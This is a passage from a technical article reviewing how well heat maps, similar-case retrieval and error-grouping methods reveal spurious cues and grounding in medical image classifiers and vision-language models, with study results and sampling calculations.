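| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation (a masking method) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, neighbours were significantly better than Grad-CAM, which did no better than a map that highlighted the most conspicuous object. All users had already seen three random images of the predicted class, so the advantage came from showing close matches, not just from showing examples. Taking the neighbours from the predicted class also helped. If the model calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, three lorikeets next to the photograph make the mistake easy to spot.

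With dogs, the same design led lay users to accept wrong labels, because neighbours from the wrong breed often looked almost identical to the dog in the photograph. About two thirds of the labels in the study were wrong, many because the researchers had altered images to fool the classifier. A user who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%, higher than any of the five groups scored on dogs. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the unaltered dog photographs to match how often each kind occurs, the neighbour group scored 82.9%, higher than the other groups and the classifier's own confidence threshold (81.1%).

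Machine-learning experts also did better with neighbours (76.7%) than with Grad-CAM (68.0%), but only 11 took part. The study measured whether people catch the model's errors, which is what a doctor needs to do, but not whether the neighbours show why the model made them.

### When the training data is secret

The companies behind the leading models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot compute influence scores for these models or retrieve the images they learned from. Outsiders usually cannot get the models' internal vectors either. A hospital can instead search its own archive with an open model's vectors, but this finds cases that the open model encodes similarly. Those cases may not have been used to train the closed model, and they cannot explain its answer.

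Similar cases can still be useful evidence about the patient, because a person can judge them directly. A radiologist who sees five earlier X-rays with confirmed diagnoses can compare them with the new one and reject a poor match, without trusting any account of the model's internals. Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Mind the gap*, a review of image retrieval in radiology. They insist on reliable diagnoses, ideally confirmed by tissue samples or other accepted standards, because even a perfect visual match can mislead if its diagnosis is unreliable. They found no commercial image retrieval system for radiology as of May 2026.

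Early studies with radiologists are promising, but they tested retrieval as a diagnostic aid, not as an explanation of a model's answer. In *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, accuracy was 55.9% with the usual reference tools and 70.6% with retrieval alone. Most of the gain came from easy cases, where accuracy rose from 65.5% to 91.2%. On the hardest cases it rose from 40.0% to 46.2%, based on only 13 readings with retrieval. *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists* reports a statistically non-significant rise in accuracy from 35.7% to 53.6% for lung diseases.

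What counts as similar also depends on the purpose. Spada and colleagues note that a radiologist making a diagnosis cares about a lesion's shape, while one monitoring treatment cares about how its volume changes, yet current systems reduce similarity to a single measure of distance. Even for a single purpose, people disagree. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, two radiologists rated the same retrieved chest CT scans on a five-point scale. One gave a score of 4 or 5 to 53% of the scans, and the other gave those scores to 76%.

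## Rare inputs and unknown cues

Someone who checks a model through heat maps or similar cases can look at only a few of the inputs it will process. Suppose a chest X-ray model relies on a hospital tag in a fraction $p$ of X-rays, and a reviewer inspects explanations for $n$ X-rays chosen at random. The probability that the reviewer sees no case of it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the reviewer needs 299 explanations if the model relies on the tag in 1% of X-rays, and 2,995 if it relies on the tag in 0.1%. At the 1% rate, ten explanations give a chance of just under 10%.

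If the reviewer recognises the problem only a fraction $s$ of the time, $ps$ replaces $p$ in the formula. At the 1% rate, a reviewer who notices one case in five would need 1,497 explanations for a 95% chance of noticing at least one. A single odd map is also easy to dismiss as noise, so the reviewer may need to see a second. Even a reviewer who never overlooks a case needs 473 explanations for a 95% chance of seeing at least two.

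Finding no faults in a sample of explanations is therefore only weak evidence that the model has none. If a fault affects 2.9% of X-rays, a reviewer who checks 100 explanations has a 5% chance of seeing no case of it. In a hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year, the fault would affect 2,900 of them.

All these figures assume that the reviewer draws at random from X-rays like those the model will later be used on. If the archive contains no tagged X-rays, $p$ is zero there and no number of explanations is enough. The value of $s$ is harder to know, and the best evidence about it comes from experiments in which researchers planted the fault themselves.

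### Classifiers with a planted cue

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a spurious cue. The classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. One cue was the hospital tag "MGH", pasted onto the training images of a single class, such as hands of children before puberty. The other cues were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

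To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called a model faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and normal if, for every cue and class, fewer than 10% switched.

They then tested four kinds of heat map, influence functions and a concept-based method called TCAV. For TCAV, a person first collects images that show a concept, such as a wrist. TCAV then finds the direction in the network's internal vectors that separates these images from others, and measures how a class's score changes with a step in that direction.

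Three measures compare the resulting explanations:

- The known-cue measure compares the faulty model's explanation of an image containing the cue with an ideal explanation that marks only the cue. A high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the faulty and normal models' explanations of an image without the cue. A high score is bad, because someone who has only such images would get no warning.
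- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' explanations of an image with the cue. A high score is bad, because a normal model could then look faulty.

The researchers compared heat maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays. Its last column compares the normal model's map with the ideal map for a faulty one.

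| Heat map | Known cue | Cause for concern | False alarm | Normal model and ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The faulty models' maps marked the tag when it was in the image, but the normal models' maps did too. With plain gradients on dogs, the normal model's map was closer to the ideal (0.76) than the faulty model's (0.71). If a map highlights the tag, that is a reason to remove the tag and run the model again, but it doesn't prove that the model uses the tag. The blur was harder to detect. On hand X-rays, its known-cue scores were between 0.13 and 0.21, so knowing about the blur in advance hardly helped.

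The cause-for-concern scores in Adebayo and colleagues' paper are poor support for its conclusion that heat maps do not reveal an unknown cue. By the paper's rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity and above 0.75 high similarity. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so the faulty and normal models produced rather different maps of the same untagged hand. Only the score for Guided Backpropagation, 0.75, fits the conclusion.

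Different maps would not necessarily alert anyone, though, because two normal networks trained from different random starting points may also produce different maps. A score of 0.37 means little without knowing how much the maps of two such networks differ. An engineer who receives a single model also has no normal copy to compare it with. The scores therefore don't settle whether the maps would alert anyone, and the paper's other tests provide stronger evidence.

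TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but missed the blur. When they tested only the six parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, they found no significant difference between faulty and normal models. With influence functions, the top-ranked training images contained the cue more often for faulty models, but a reviewer would see this only after choosing a test image with the cue. The top-ranked images also belonged to the correct class more often for faulty models, which a reviewer could easily take as a good sign.

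Software can also propose concepts by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones. This removes the need to name the tag in advance. However, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tested and did not work for stripes or blur.

### The user study

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told only one of two groups that the model might rely on spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

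| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who had not been told about the cue did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any of the methods. Of those who had been told, only TCAV users rejected them, probably because a chart of concept scores can list the cue by name.

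The explanations still had some use. Among people who had not been warned about cues, those who saw any kind of explanation gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, one point lower than those who saw only predictions. That is doubt rather than rejection, but in a hospital doubt might be enough to start an investigation. Warnings also had a drawback, because TCAV users who had been told about cues rated the normal model lower too. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, and people who had been warned and saw only predictions preferred the faulty model to the normal one, which makes no sense as a judgement of quality.

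### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the three measures are hard to interpret. They built ideal heat maps for a toy task and compared them with maps of pure noise. The noise maps scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, where the ideal maps scored 1.000, and 0.996 on each of the other two measures. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity of almost zero between two random images, so the similarity index probably depends heavily on how software scales the maps. A rule of thumb from one experiment may therefore fail in another. The measures also use a different kind of similarity for each type of explanation, so a heat map's score can't be compared with a concept method's score.

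The alternative that Cardozo and colleagues propose replaces the human viewer with a second classifier:

1. Train 100 models that rely on a cue and 100 that do not, each from a different random start.
2. Compute explanations from 70 models of each kind.
3. Train a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model produced it.
4. Measure its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models.

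That accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. Guessing would score 0.5, and the noise maps scored 0.512. The score is based on a result from information theory: the best possible classifier would have an average loss of $1 - D_\text{JS}$ bits, where $D_\text{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations from the two kinds of model. The divergence is 0 if the two sets of explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap.

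The researchers tested Integrated Gradients, TracIn (an influence method) and a concept method on two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. The cues were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image.

| Images and cue | Heat maps | Influential examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
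| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

All the scores are above 0.5. On 3dshapes, the classifier identified faulty models from heat maps almost perfectly, even when the image lacked the cue and belonged to an unrelated class. People could see nothing suspicious in those maps. The maps' cause-for-concern scores were between 0.81 and 0.85, which would count as high similarity under the earlier rule. So maps can score high on that measure and still contain traces of the fault.

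This result is more favourable to explanations, but it does not contradict the user study, because Cardozo and colleagues measured how much information an explanation contains, while Adebayo and colleagues measured what people did with it. The second classifier had also learned from 70 models with the same fault it had to detect. A hospital that could produce those 70 models would already know the cue. The approach could become practical if a classifier trained on some cues could recognise models that rely on others, but this experiment did not test that.

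### Choosing which explanations to inspect

Random sampling wastes effort when most explanations look alike. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, therefore proposed SP-LIME, which picks a small and varied set. The software first computes a LIME explanation for every input in a pool. Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight of feature $j$ in the explanation of input $i$. The method gives each feature an overall importance $I_j$ and looks for the set $V$ of at most $B$ inputs whose explanations include the most important features:

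$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}, \qquad c(V) = \sum_j I_j\,\mathbb{1}\big[\text{some } i\in V \text{ has } |W_{ij}|>0\big]$$

Finding the best set of inputs is computationally hard, but repeatedly adding the input that contributes most produces a set with at least 63% of the maximum possible value. An input whose features are already in the set adds nothing, so the method does not keep choosing near-copies.

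In a simulation with book and DVD reviews, two classifiers were almost equally accurate on the validation data, but one relied more on artificial cues that stopped working on new data. SP-LIME helped a simulated user choose the better classifier more often than randomly picked explanations did, particularly when the user saw only a few.

People then compared two classifiers that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. One, which had learned from words in the message headers, was more accurate on the original test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on websites about the same two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Each person saw explanations for six posts. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), 75% of participants chose the better classifier when the posts were picked at random, and more did so when SP-LIME picked them.

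The cues in those posts were common. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, so at least one of six random examples would include it 77% of the time. The importance formula favours common features over rare ones, though the square root reduces the gap. If all weights are 1, a feature used in 10,000 explanations has an importance of 100, and one used in ten has an importance of 3.2. The method therefore covers the common features first, and a small budget may run out before it reaches the rare one.

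SP-LIME needs an explanation for every input in the pool. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that explaining a photo classifier's predictions took ten minutes per image. At that rate, a pool of 10,000 images would have taken 69 days. SP-LIME also needs features that different inputs can share, so they left images to future work. They also point out that no set of superpixels can explain a model that labels any sepia-toned picture "retro". A blurred background poses a similar problem.

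### Grouping heat maps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which searches images without relying on shared features. It computes a heat map for every image of a class and groups the maps by similarity. A large gap between successive eigenvalues of a matrix built from those similarities suggests that the maps form distinct groups. A person then looks at examples from each group. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes tools for carrying out these steps over a whole dataset.

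On a collection of 9,963 photographs, the method found four patterns in how an older type of classifier recognised horses. One group of maps highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted a source tag in the corner, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. Removing the tag lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

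Random sampling could have found that tag too, since a sample of 14 horse pictures has a 95% chance of including at least one with the tag. It was harder to discover that a neural network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from the padding that software adds at the edges to make pictures square. The researchers had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this, and only the grouping revealed it. Here the problem was a low $s$ rather than a low $p$, because the maps showed the evidence, but it didn't look like a fault until many similar maps were side by side.

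The method can find a cue only if enough images contain it to form a group and it produces a similar pattern on each map. Images with the horse tag formed two groups because the tag's position differed between upright and wide pictures. If a tag could appear anywhere, the images with it would probably be scattered over many small groups. If only ten of 10,000 X-rays had such a tag, a reviewer could easily mistake those groups for noise.

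### Grouping errors

Another approach groups the model's mistakes instead of producing heat maps. *CB-SLICE* (2026) reviews several versions. GEORGE clusters the model's internal vectors within each class, and Spotlight looks for dense regions of these vectors where the model does badly. Domino groups similar errors using CLIP's vectors. Because CLIP places images and text in the same space, Domino can also attach a description to each group, such as "X-rays with a pacemaker".

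However, the description comes from CLIP, not from the model that made the errors. *CB-SLICE* raises this objection and instead uses networks that score named concepts and compute their answers from those scores. It searches among these concepts, which ties the description to the decision but requires this kind of network.

All these methods need labels to tell which answers are wrong. Confirming that a group of errors has a common cause takes further work. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this work in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*. Their software selects the errors whose grouping is least certain, and a person labels them. On several groups of errors in detecting toxic comments, it reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the labels. Images may be harder. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks for error groups mostly use image classifiers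 and artificial cues. It instead offers expert-labelled groups of real failures by object detectors and a segmentation model.

Grouping errors can also miss cues that heat maps can reveal. If every tagged X-ray in the test data shows the disease, a model that relies on the tag makes no mistakes on them, so there are no errors to group. SpRAy can still find the tag because it also works on correct answers. Even when a cue does cause errors, there may be very few of them. If a model gets 1,000 of 10,000 X-rays wrong, and a cue appears in ten X-rays and misleads the model on five of them, the search has to find those five among the 1,000 errors.

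*FailureAtlas* (2025) criticises such searches for depending on a fixed test set and proposes creating new test cases during the search. It does this for text-to-image models, where a new test case is just another prompt. Doing the same for a model that reads X-rays would require realistic new images and the right answer for each.

### Explaining a whole behaviour with concepts

The concept-based method of Canizales and colleagues finds small sets of concepts that recur across images showing the same behaviour, such as trucks that a classifier failed to recognise. With the right method of erasing concepts, five or fewer explanations accounted for all the images in each of the four behaviours they report in detail, excluding images that the method could not explain even with the complete list of concepts.

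Many other explanations applied to only a few images each. Canizales and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on the few common explanations, which is sensible for understanding typical behaviour. A search for rare faults would have to start with the unusual ones, which include both real corner cases and artifacts of the method. Even some common explanations were strange. One for pictures of ships consisted of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The classifier may rely on an odd feature, or the software may have translated the classifier's internal vectors badly.

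The tests used lists of 150 to 300 concepts. The method also needs enough images that show the behaviour, and groups of misclassified images typically had fewer than 100. The researchers plan to extend the method to models that write text.

### When a class is rare

A sample of common cases may not show how a model handles rare ones, because the model may treat the two differently. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present evidence of this in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*. They trained one classifier on a balanced collection of small photographs in 100 classes and another on a version in which some classes had few examples. They then compared the two classifiers' class activation maps, a relative of Grad-CAM, for the same images. The maps were very similar for common classes and much less similar for rare ones.

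They attribute this to the training pictures. When a class has only a few examples, their backgrounds are likely to be similar, so the background predicts the label as well as the object does. In their example, the map for a tench, a common class, covered the fish, while the map for a speedboat, a rare one, shifted to the sea. Similarly, if all the training X-rays of a rare heart defect came from one specialist clinic, a model could learn the look of images from that clinic's scanner.

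The comparison is indirect, because a map that differs from the balanced classifier's may reflect either a spurious cue or a class that the network learned badly. The classifiers were also small, and a large vision-language model may behave differently. As a remedy, Wan and colleagues train the network to make its maps for rare classes resemble those for common ones. This improved accuracy, but a tidy map is weaker evidence that the network uses the object after this training, which directly rewarded such maps.

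Models do not always perform worse on rare findings. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) compared performance on common and rare findings in two large collections of chest X-rays, using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores an image with the finding higher than one without it. On CheXpert, the AUC fell from 0.84 for the most common findings to 0.78 for the rarest. On ChestX-ray14, it rose from 0.73–0.76 to 0.81–0.83. The most common findings in ChestX-ray14 include infiltration, which is hard to recognise, while several rare ones look distinctive. A reviewer who selects cases only for their rarity could therefore miss those where the model is weakest.

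Researchers seldom report the quality of explanations separately for rare classes. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) removed up to 95% of the weights from medical image classifiers. Accuracy generally fell earlier and further on rare classes, while the quality of Grad-CAM maps depended mainly on the method used to choose those weights. But although they calculated accuracy for each class, they calculated map quality only as an average over 500 test images. The rarest finding in their chest X-ray test set appears in 55 of 21,081 images, so a sample of 500 would include about one image with it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether explanations for rare diseases deteriorate first.

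### Vision-language models and new surroundings

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) hypothesises that accidental correlations persist in large vision-language models, even though training on far more varied data than these classifiers use might be expected to break them up. Its benchmark collects situations without artificially planted cues in which a model may rely on a pattern that usually, but not always, holds.

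Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, search for cues that nobody has named. Their method applies to image search with models such as CLIP. A second model writes a caption for every image, and a language model extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions. The software then compares how often each item $e$ appears among the highest-ranked images and in the whole collection:

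$$\Delta(e) = p_\text{top}(e) - p_\text{all}(e)$$

When the query was "person", one model, AIMv2, favoured pictures with the caption item "Asian woman" by 18.7 percentage points and "smiling" by 12.3. Across the models tested, 14 of 15 such associations had the same direction on a second collection of faces, which is good evidence that they come from the models and not just from one set of pictures.

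The captions do not need to be perfect. If the captioning model mentions an item in a fraction $\alpha$ of the images that contain it and a fraction $\beta$ of those that do not, then on average

$$\Delta_\text{observed} = (\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_\text{true}$$

so the direction is right whenever $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. The size can shrink a lot, however. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a true difference of 20 points looks like 4, which is below the 5-point threshold that Parent and colleagues use in most of their results. The formula also assumes that captioning errors are equally common among the highest-ranked images and the rest, which could fail if the two models share a bias.

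An item has to appear at least ten times to be included, which is 0.5% of a collection of 2,000 images, the largest size tested. A tag on 0.1% of those images would appear only twice and be missed, as would any cue that captions do not mention, such as a slight blur. A person also has to decide which associations are harmful, because the method measures only how often things occur together.

Even a cue that is rare in the data a hospital used for testing can become common after a change of scanner or patients. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, predict what such a change does to vision-language models. To measure how much a model relies on the surroundings of an object, they erase the object from a photograph, leave its usual companions, and ask whether the object is there. They then ask about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. The difference between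 the two error rates is the model's reliance on the cue, so errors caused by the editing itself largely cancel out. The predicted error in new surroundings is

$$\widehat{E} = E_0 + \sum_j R_j\, d_j$$

where $E_0$ is the error on the original data, $R_j$ is the reliance on cue $j$, and $d_j$ is the share of new questions on which that cue suggests the wrong answer.

Suppose model A has an original error of 10% and a reliance of 40 points, while model B has an original error of 14% and a reliance of 8 points. If the cue is misleading on 5% of questions, the predicted errors are 12% for A and 14.4% for B. If it is misleading on 25%, they are 20% and 16%. At the higher rate, A is the worse choice for the new hospital despite its lower error on the original data, and explanations of typical original cases would do little to reveal this.

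Mohammad and Younis tested 40 open vision-language models. How much a model relied on words pasted into a picture predicted whether real stickers would fool it. The rank correlation was 0.93 on nine models not used to design the score. On new images from two collections, where the surroundings were misleading for most questions, choosing a model by its predicted error instead of its original error reduced the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8%. On a third collection, the method did not produce the improvement the researchers had predicted.

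The method measures reliance with 100 edited images per cue, far fewer than the thousands of explanations needed to find a rare behaviour by chance, but someone has to name the cue or derive it from labels showing which objects appear together. Estimating how often the cue misleads in the new surroundings takes another 650 to 1,200 labelled examples. Each cue also needs its own test. Across 18 models, reliance on surroundings had no clear relation to reliance on overlaid text (correlation −0.34, 95% interval −0.76 to 0.20), so a model that resists one can still be easy to mislead with the other.

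## Do heat maps show what drives an answer about a chest X-ray?

Radiologists have outlined findings on thousands of chest X-rays, so researchers can check whether a heat map highlights the same areas. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on ten findings, from an enlarged heart to implanted devices such as pacemakers. The heat maps were made for image classifiers. Two radiologists drew reference outlines on the test X-rays, and three others independently outlined the same findings to provide a human score for comparison.

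Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121, an older classifier, generally did best. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap with the reference outlines (intersection over union, or IoU) was 26.6% lower than the radiologists'. Its hit rate, the share of maps whose hottest point fell inside the outline, was 29.4% lower. The gaps were largest for lung lesions, at 76.2% and 65.9%. The maps could be inaccurate even for findings the model detected well. For implanted devices, the model's AUC was 0.969, but the hottest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

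Heat maps were worst for findings that were small, elongated or irregular in shape. Saporta and colleagues suspect that the cause is Grad-CAM's coarse 14 by 14 grid. On an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, each cell covers a square roughly 140 pixels on a side, which is larger than many nodules.

The maps overlapped the reference more than the radiologists did on two findings: consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, and atelectasis, where part of the lung collapses. These areas have vague edges, and radiologists often disagree about where to draw them. Even for the heart, the radiologists' average overlap with the reference was only 0.72. The maps had no such advantage in hit rate.

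### What a matching outline leaves open

Saporta and colleagues point out that poor overlap can have more than one cause. The model may rely on something irrelevant, such as a hospital tag, and the map may correctly show this. Or the model may use the right region while the map misrepresents it. The overlap score is low in both cases, although a hospital should reject the model in the first and the map in the second.

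Good overlap is ambiguous too, because some findings are nearly always in the same place. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* measures this with position controls. The software draws a box around the bright part of a classifier's heat map, and the controls are boxes of the same size in a shifted, random or central position. For an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position got a perfect score, so a high score on that finding is no evidence that the map responds to the patient's X-ray. Two common kinds of map beat the strongest control on two to four of seven findings in one collection and on two of eight in another. Three radiologists beat it on four to seven, which shows that the test can be passed.

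The same paper's method, PACE, made a classifier's map more accurate about the disease but less faithful to the classifier. PACE multiplies the classifier's map by a second map showing how unusual each patch looks compared with the same patch in 1,000 other X-rays. The second map comes from a separate network that never saw a diagnosis, and it adds information that the classifier does not use. The combined map overlapped the radiologists' boxes better than the classifier's own map did, but of the three maps tested, it agreed least with the effect of hiding patches from the classifier.

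### Editing the finding out

Xiong and colleagues wanted reference regions that a model had demonstrably used. They took 6,170 questions from three collections of X-rays in which experts had marked the findings, and put each question to six open vision-language models. A question stayed in the benchmark for a given model only if it passed three checks:

1. The model answers the original question correctly.
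2. An image editor called RadEdit removes the finding from the marked region, and the model's answer flips.
3. The editor changes everything outside the marked region instead, once with the instruction to remove the finding and once to remove any abnormality. The answer stays the same both times.

The second check shows that the answer depends on what is in the region. The third removes models that react to any edit. Xiong and colleagues ran the procedure twice, once for direct yes/no answers and once for answers after step-by-step reasoning. The result, MedGround-Bench, has 3,940 samples, of which 1,880 are direct and 2,060 are reasoning. The filter establishes only that the marked region is necessary, so the model may still use evidence elsewhere in the image.

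The filter depends on the quality of the edits. Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, describe how a newer editor works. It adds noise to an encoded version of the X-ray and removes the noise in 50 steps, along two parallel paths, one with the editing instruction and one without. At each step, a learned gate decides for every position how much of each path to keep. The software then pastes the result $y$ into the original X-ray $x$ through a mask $A$:

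$$x_\text{edited} = (1-A)\odot x + A\odot y$$

The final step pastes the original pixels back wherever the mask is zero, because the generator also alters parts of the image it should leave alone. Pasting reduced the average pixel error in those parts from 0.0190 to 0.0075, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Afaq and Raza tested the editor on 2,400 requests to add or remove one of six findings. It made the requested change in 97.4% of cases, and in 93.5% it did so without changing another finding or leaving visible artefacts. Two readers who did not know which method had produced each image assessed 240 requests, and the final figure after they settled disagreements was 93.3%.

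Even a small error rate can matter when few answers pass the filter. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions correctly and 50 of those answers depend on the marked region. If artefacts inside the region flip just 2% of the other 950, another 19 answers pass the second check, so more than a quarter of the 69 that pass do so by mistake. Editing the background would not necessarily expose these mistakes, because the artefacts appear only when the editor works inside the region. The editor may also leave traces of the finding, in which case a model that reads the X-ray well will keep saying yes and be wrongly excluded from the benchmark.

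### How few answers pass

The table gives the share of all questions that each model answered correctly, and the share that also passed both editing checks ("grounded").

| Collection | Model | Direct: correct | Direct: correct and grounded | Reasoning: correct | Reasoning: correct and grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImaGenome | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 50.5% | 7.5% | 60.0% | 4.0% |
| ImaGenome | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 41.4% | 3.9% | 44.1% | 4.0% |
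| ImaGenome | Gemma 3 4B | 84.7% | 3.0% | 92.0% | 4.6% |
| ImaGenome | Gemma 3 12B | 76.5% | 6.9% | 86.0% | 5.6% |
| ImaGenome | MedGemma 4B | 57.9% | 19.9% | 51.5% | 17.6% |
| ImaGenome | MedGemma 1.5 4B | 66.3% | 16.1% | 60.6% | 20.3% |
| VinDr-CXR | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 26.1% | 1.4% | 49.5% | 3.8% |
| VinDr-CXR | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 22.7% | 2.1% | 34.6% | 2.2% |
| VinDr-CXR | Gemma 3 4B | 58.3% | 5.1% | 86.6% | 7.2% |
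| VinDr-CXR | Gemma 3 12B | 53.0% | 3.8% | 67.2% | 3.0% |
| VinDr-CXR | MedGemma 4B | 45.7% | 4.4% | 44.1% | 4.6% |
| VinDr-CXR | MedGemma 1.5 4B | 49.3% | 3.7% | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| PadChest-GR | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 24.6% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 4.3% |
| PadChest-GR | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 17.4% | 1.6% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| PadChest-GR | Gemma 3 4B | 47.8% | 2.7% | 77.6% | 4.8% |
| PadChest-GR | Gemma 3 12B | 64.5% | 4.0% | 66.5% | 4.1% |
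| PadChest-GR | MedGemma 4B | 56.3% | 7.2% | 51.9% | 6.3% |
| PadChest-GR | MedGemma 1.5 4B | 68.2% | 6.3% | 49.7% | 6.8% |

Across all models and collections, about 5% of direct answers were both correct and grounded. The figure was 2.3% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 4.9% for Lingshu 7B, a version of the same model with medical training. The benchmark's findings about heat maps therefore cover about one answer in twenty.

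Every question is about a finding that is present, so a model that always says yes would get 100% of them right and ground none. Gemma 3 4B, reasoning step by step, answered 92.0% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but only 4.6% were also grounded. A tendency to say yes could explain much of that gap, which could be tested with questions about absent findings.

Some excluded answers may be based on sound evidence. Xiong and colleagues mention the ratio of heart width to chest width. A model that uses this ratio to judge whether a heart is enlarged relies on the edges of the chest as well as the heart, so editing the background could change its answer and cause that answer to be excluded. Of the 804 direct samples from ImaGenome, only 35 have a marked region that includes the heart, while 767 have one that includes the lungs.

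The filter also removes every wrong answer because, as Xiong and colleagues sensibly note, nobody knows which region should count as the evidence for a mistake. But a doctor needs an explanation most when the model is wrong.

### How eleven methods scored

Xiong and colleagues kept the top tenth of each heat map's non-zero values, drew a box around each connected bright area, and compared the boxes with the experts' region. The table gives the IoU for direct answers, averaged over the six models. MedFocus is the researchers' own method.

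| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from one selected head | 15.9% | 6.9% | 14.3% |
| Attention rollout | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 5.7% | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5% | 8.5% | 20.3% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.5% | 7.4% | 18.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.7% | 9.4% | 13.1% |
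| Asking the model for a box | 8.2% | 2.5% | 7.6% |
| Asking the model for a region, then outlining it | 37.6% | 8.3% | 21.8% |
| Occlusion | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| RISE | 19.2% | 10.1% | 16.8% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

Gradient-weighted attention was the best existing method on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, but it did not locate regions precisely. On ImaGenome, its boxes contained 99.9% of the region experts had marked (recall), but only 39.2% of the area inside the boxes belonged to that region (precision). On VinDr-CXR, its boxes always contained the whole region, with a precision of 7.7%. The boxes probably cover most of the X-ray, and the method scores well on ImaGenome because the marked regions there are large.

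On VinDr-CXR, which has smaller marked regions, occlusion did best of the eleven, at 13.6%. It also had the highest precision of any method, including MedFocus, on both VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR.

The scores are low partly because of how the heat maps were converted into boxes. When the researchers chose the cutoff separately for each method and model, using 144 other questions, the average IoU rose from 13.2% to 26.4% for Integrated Gradients, from 14.0% to 25.3% for attention from one head, and from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion. The score for Integrated Gradients doubled even though the cutoff has nothing to do with how the method explains the model. After tuning, these three very different methods scored within about one point of each other, all well below MedFocus at 37.9%.

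### Does the scoring favour MedFocus?

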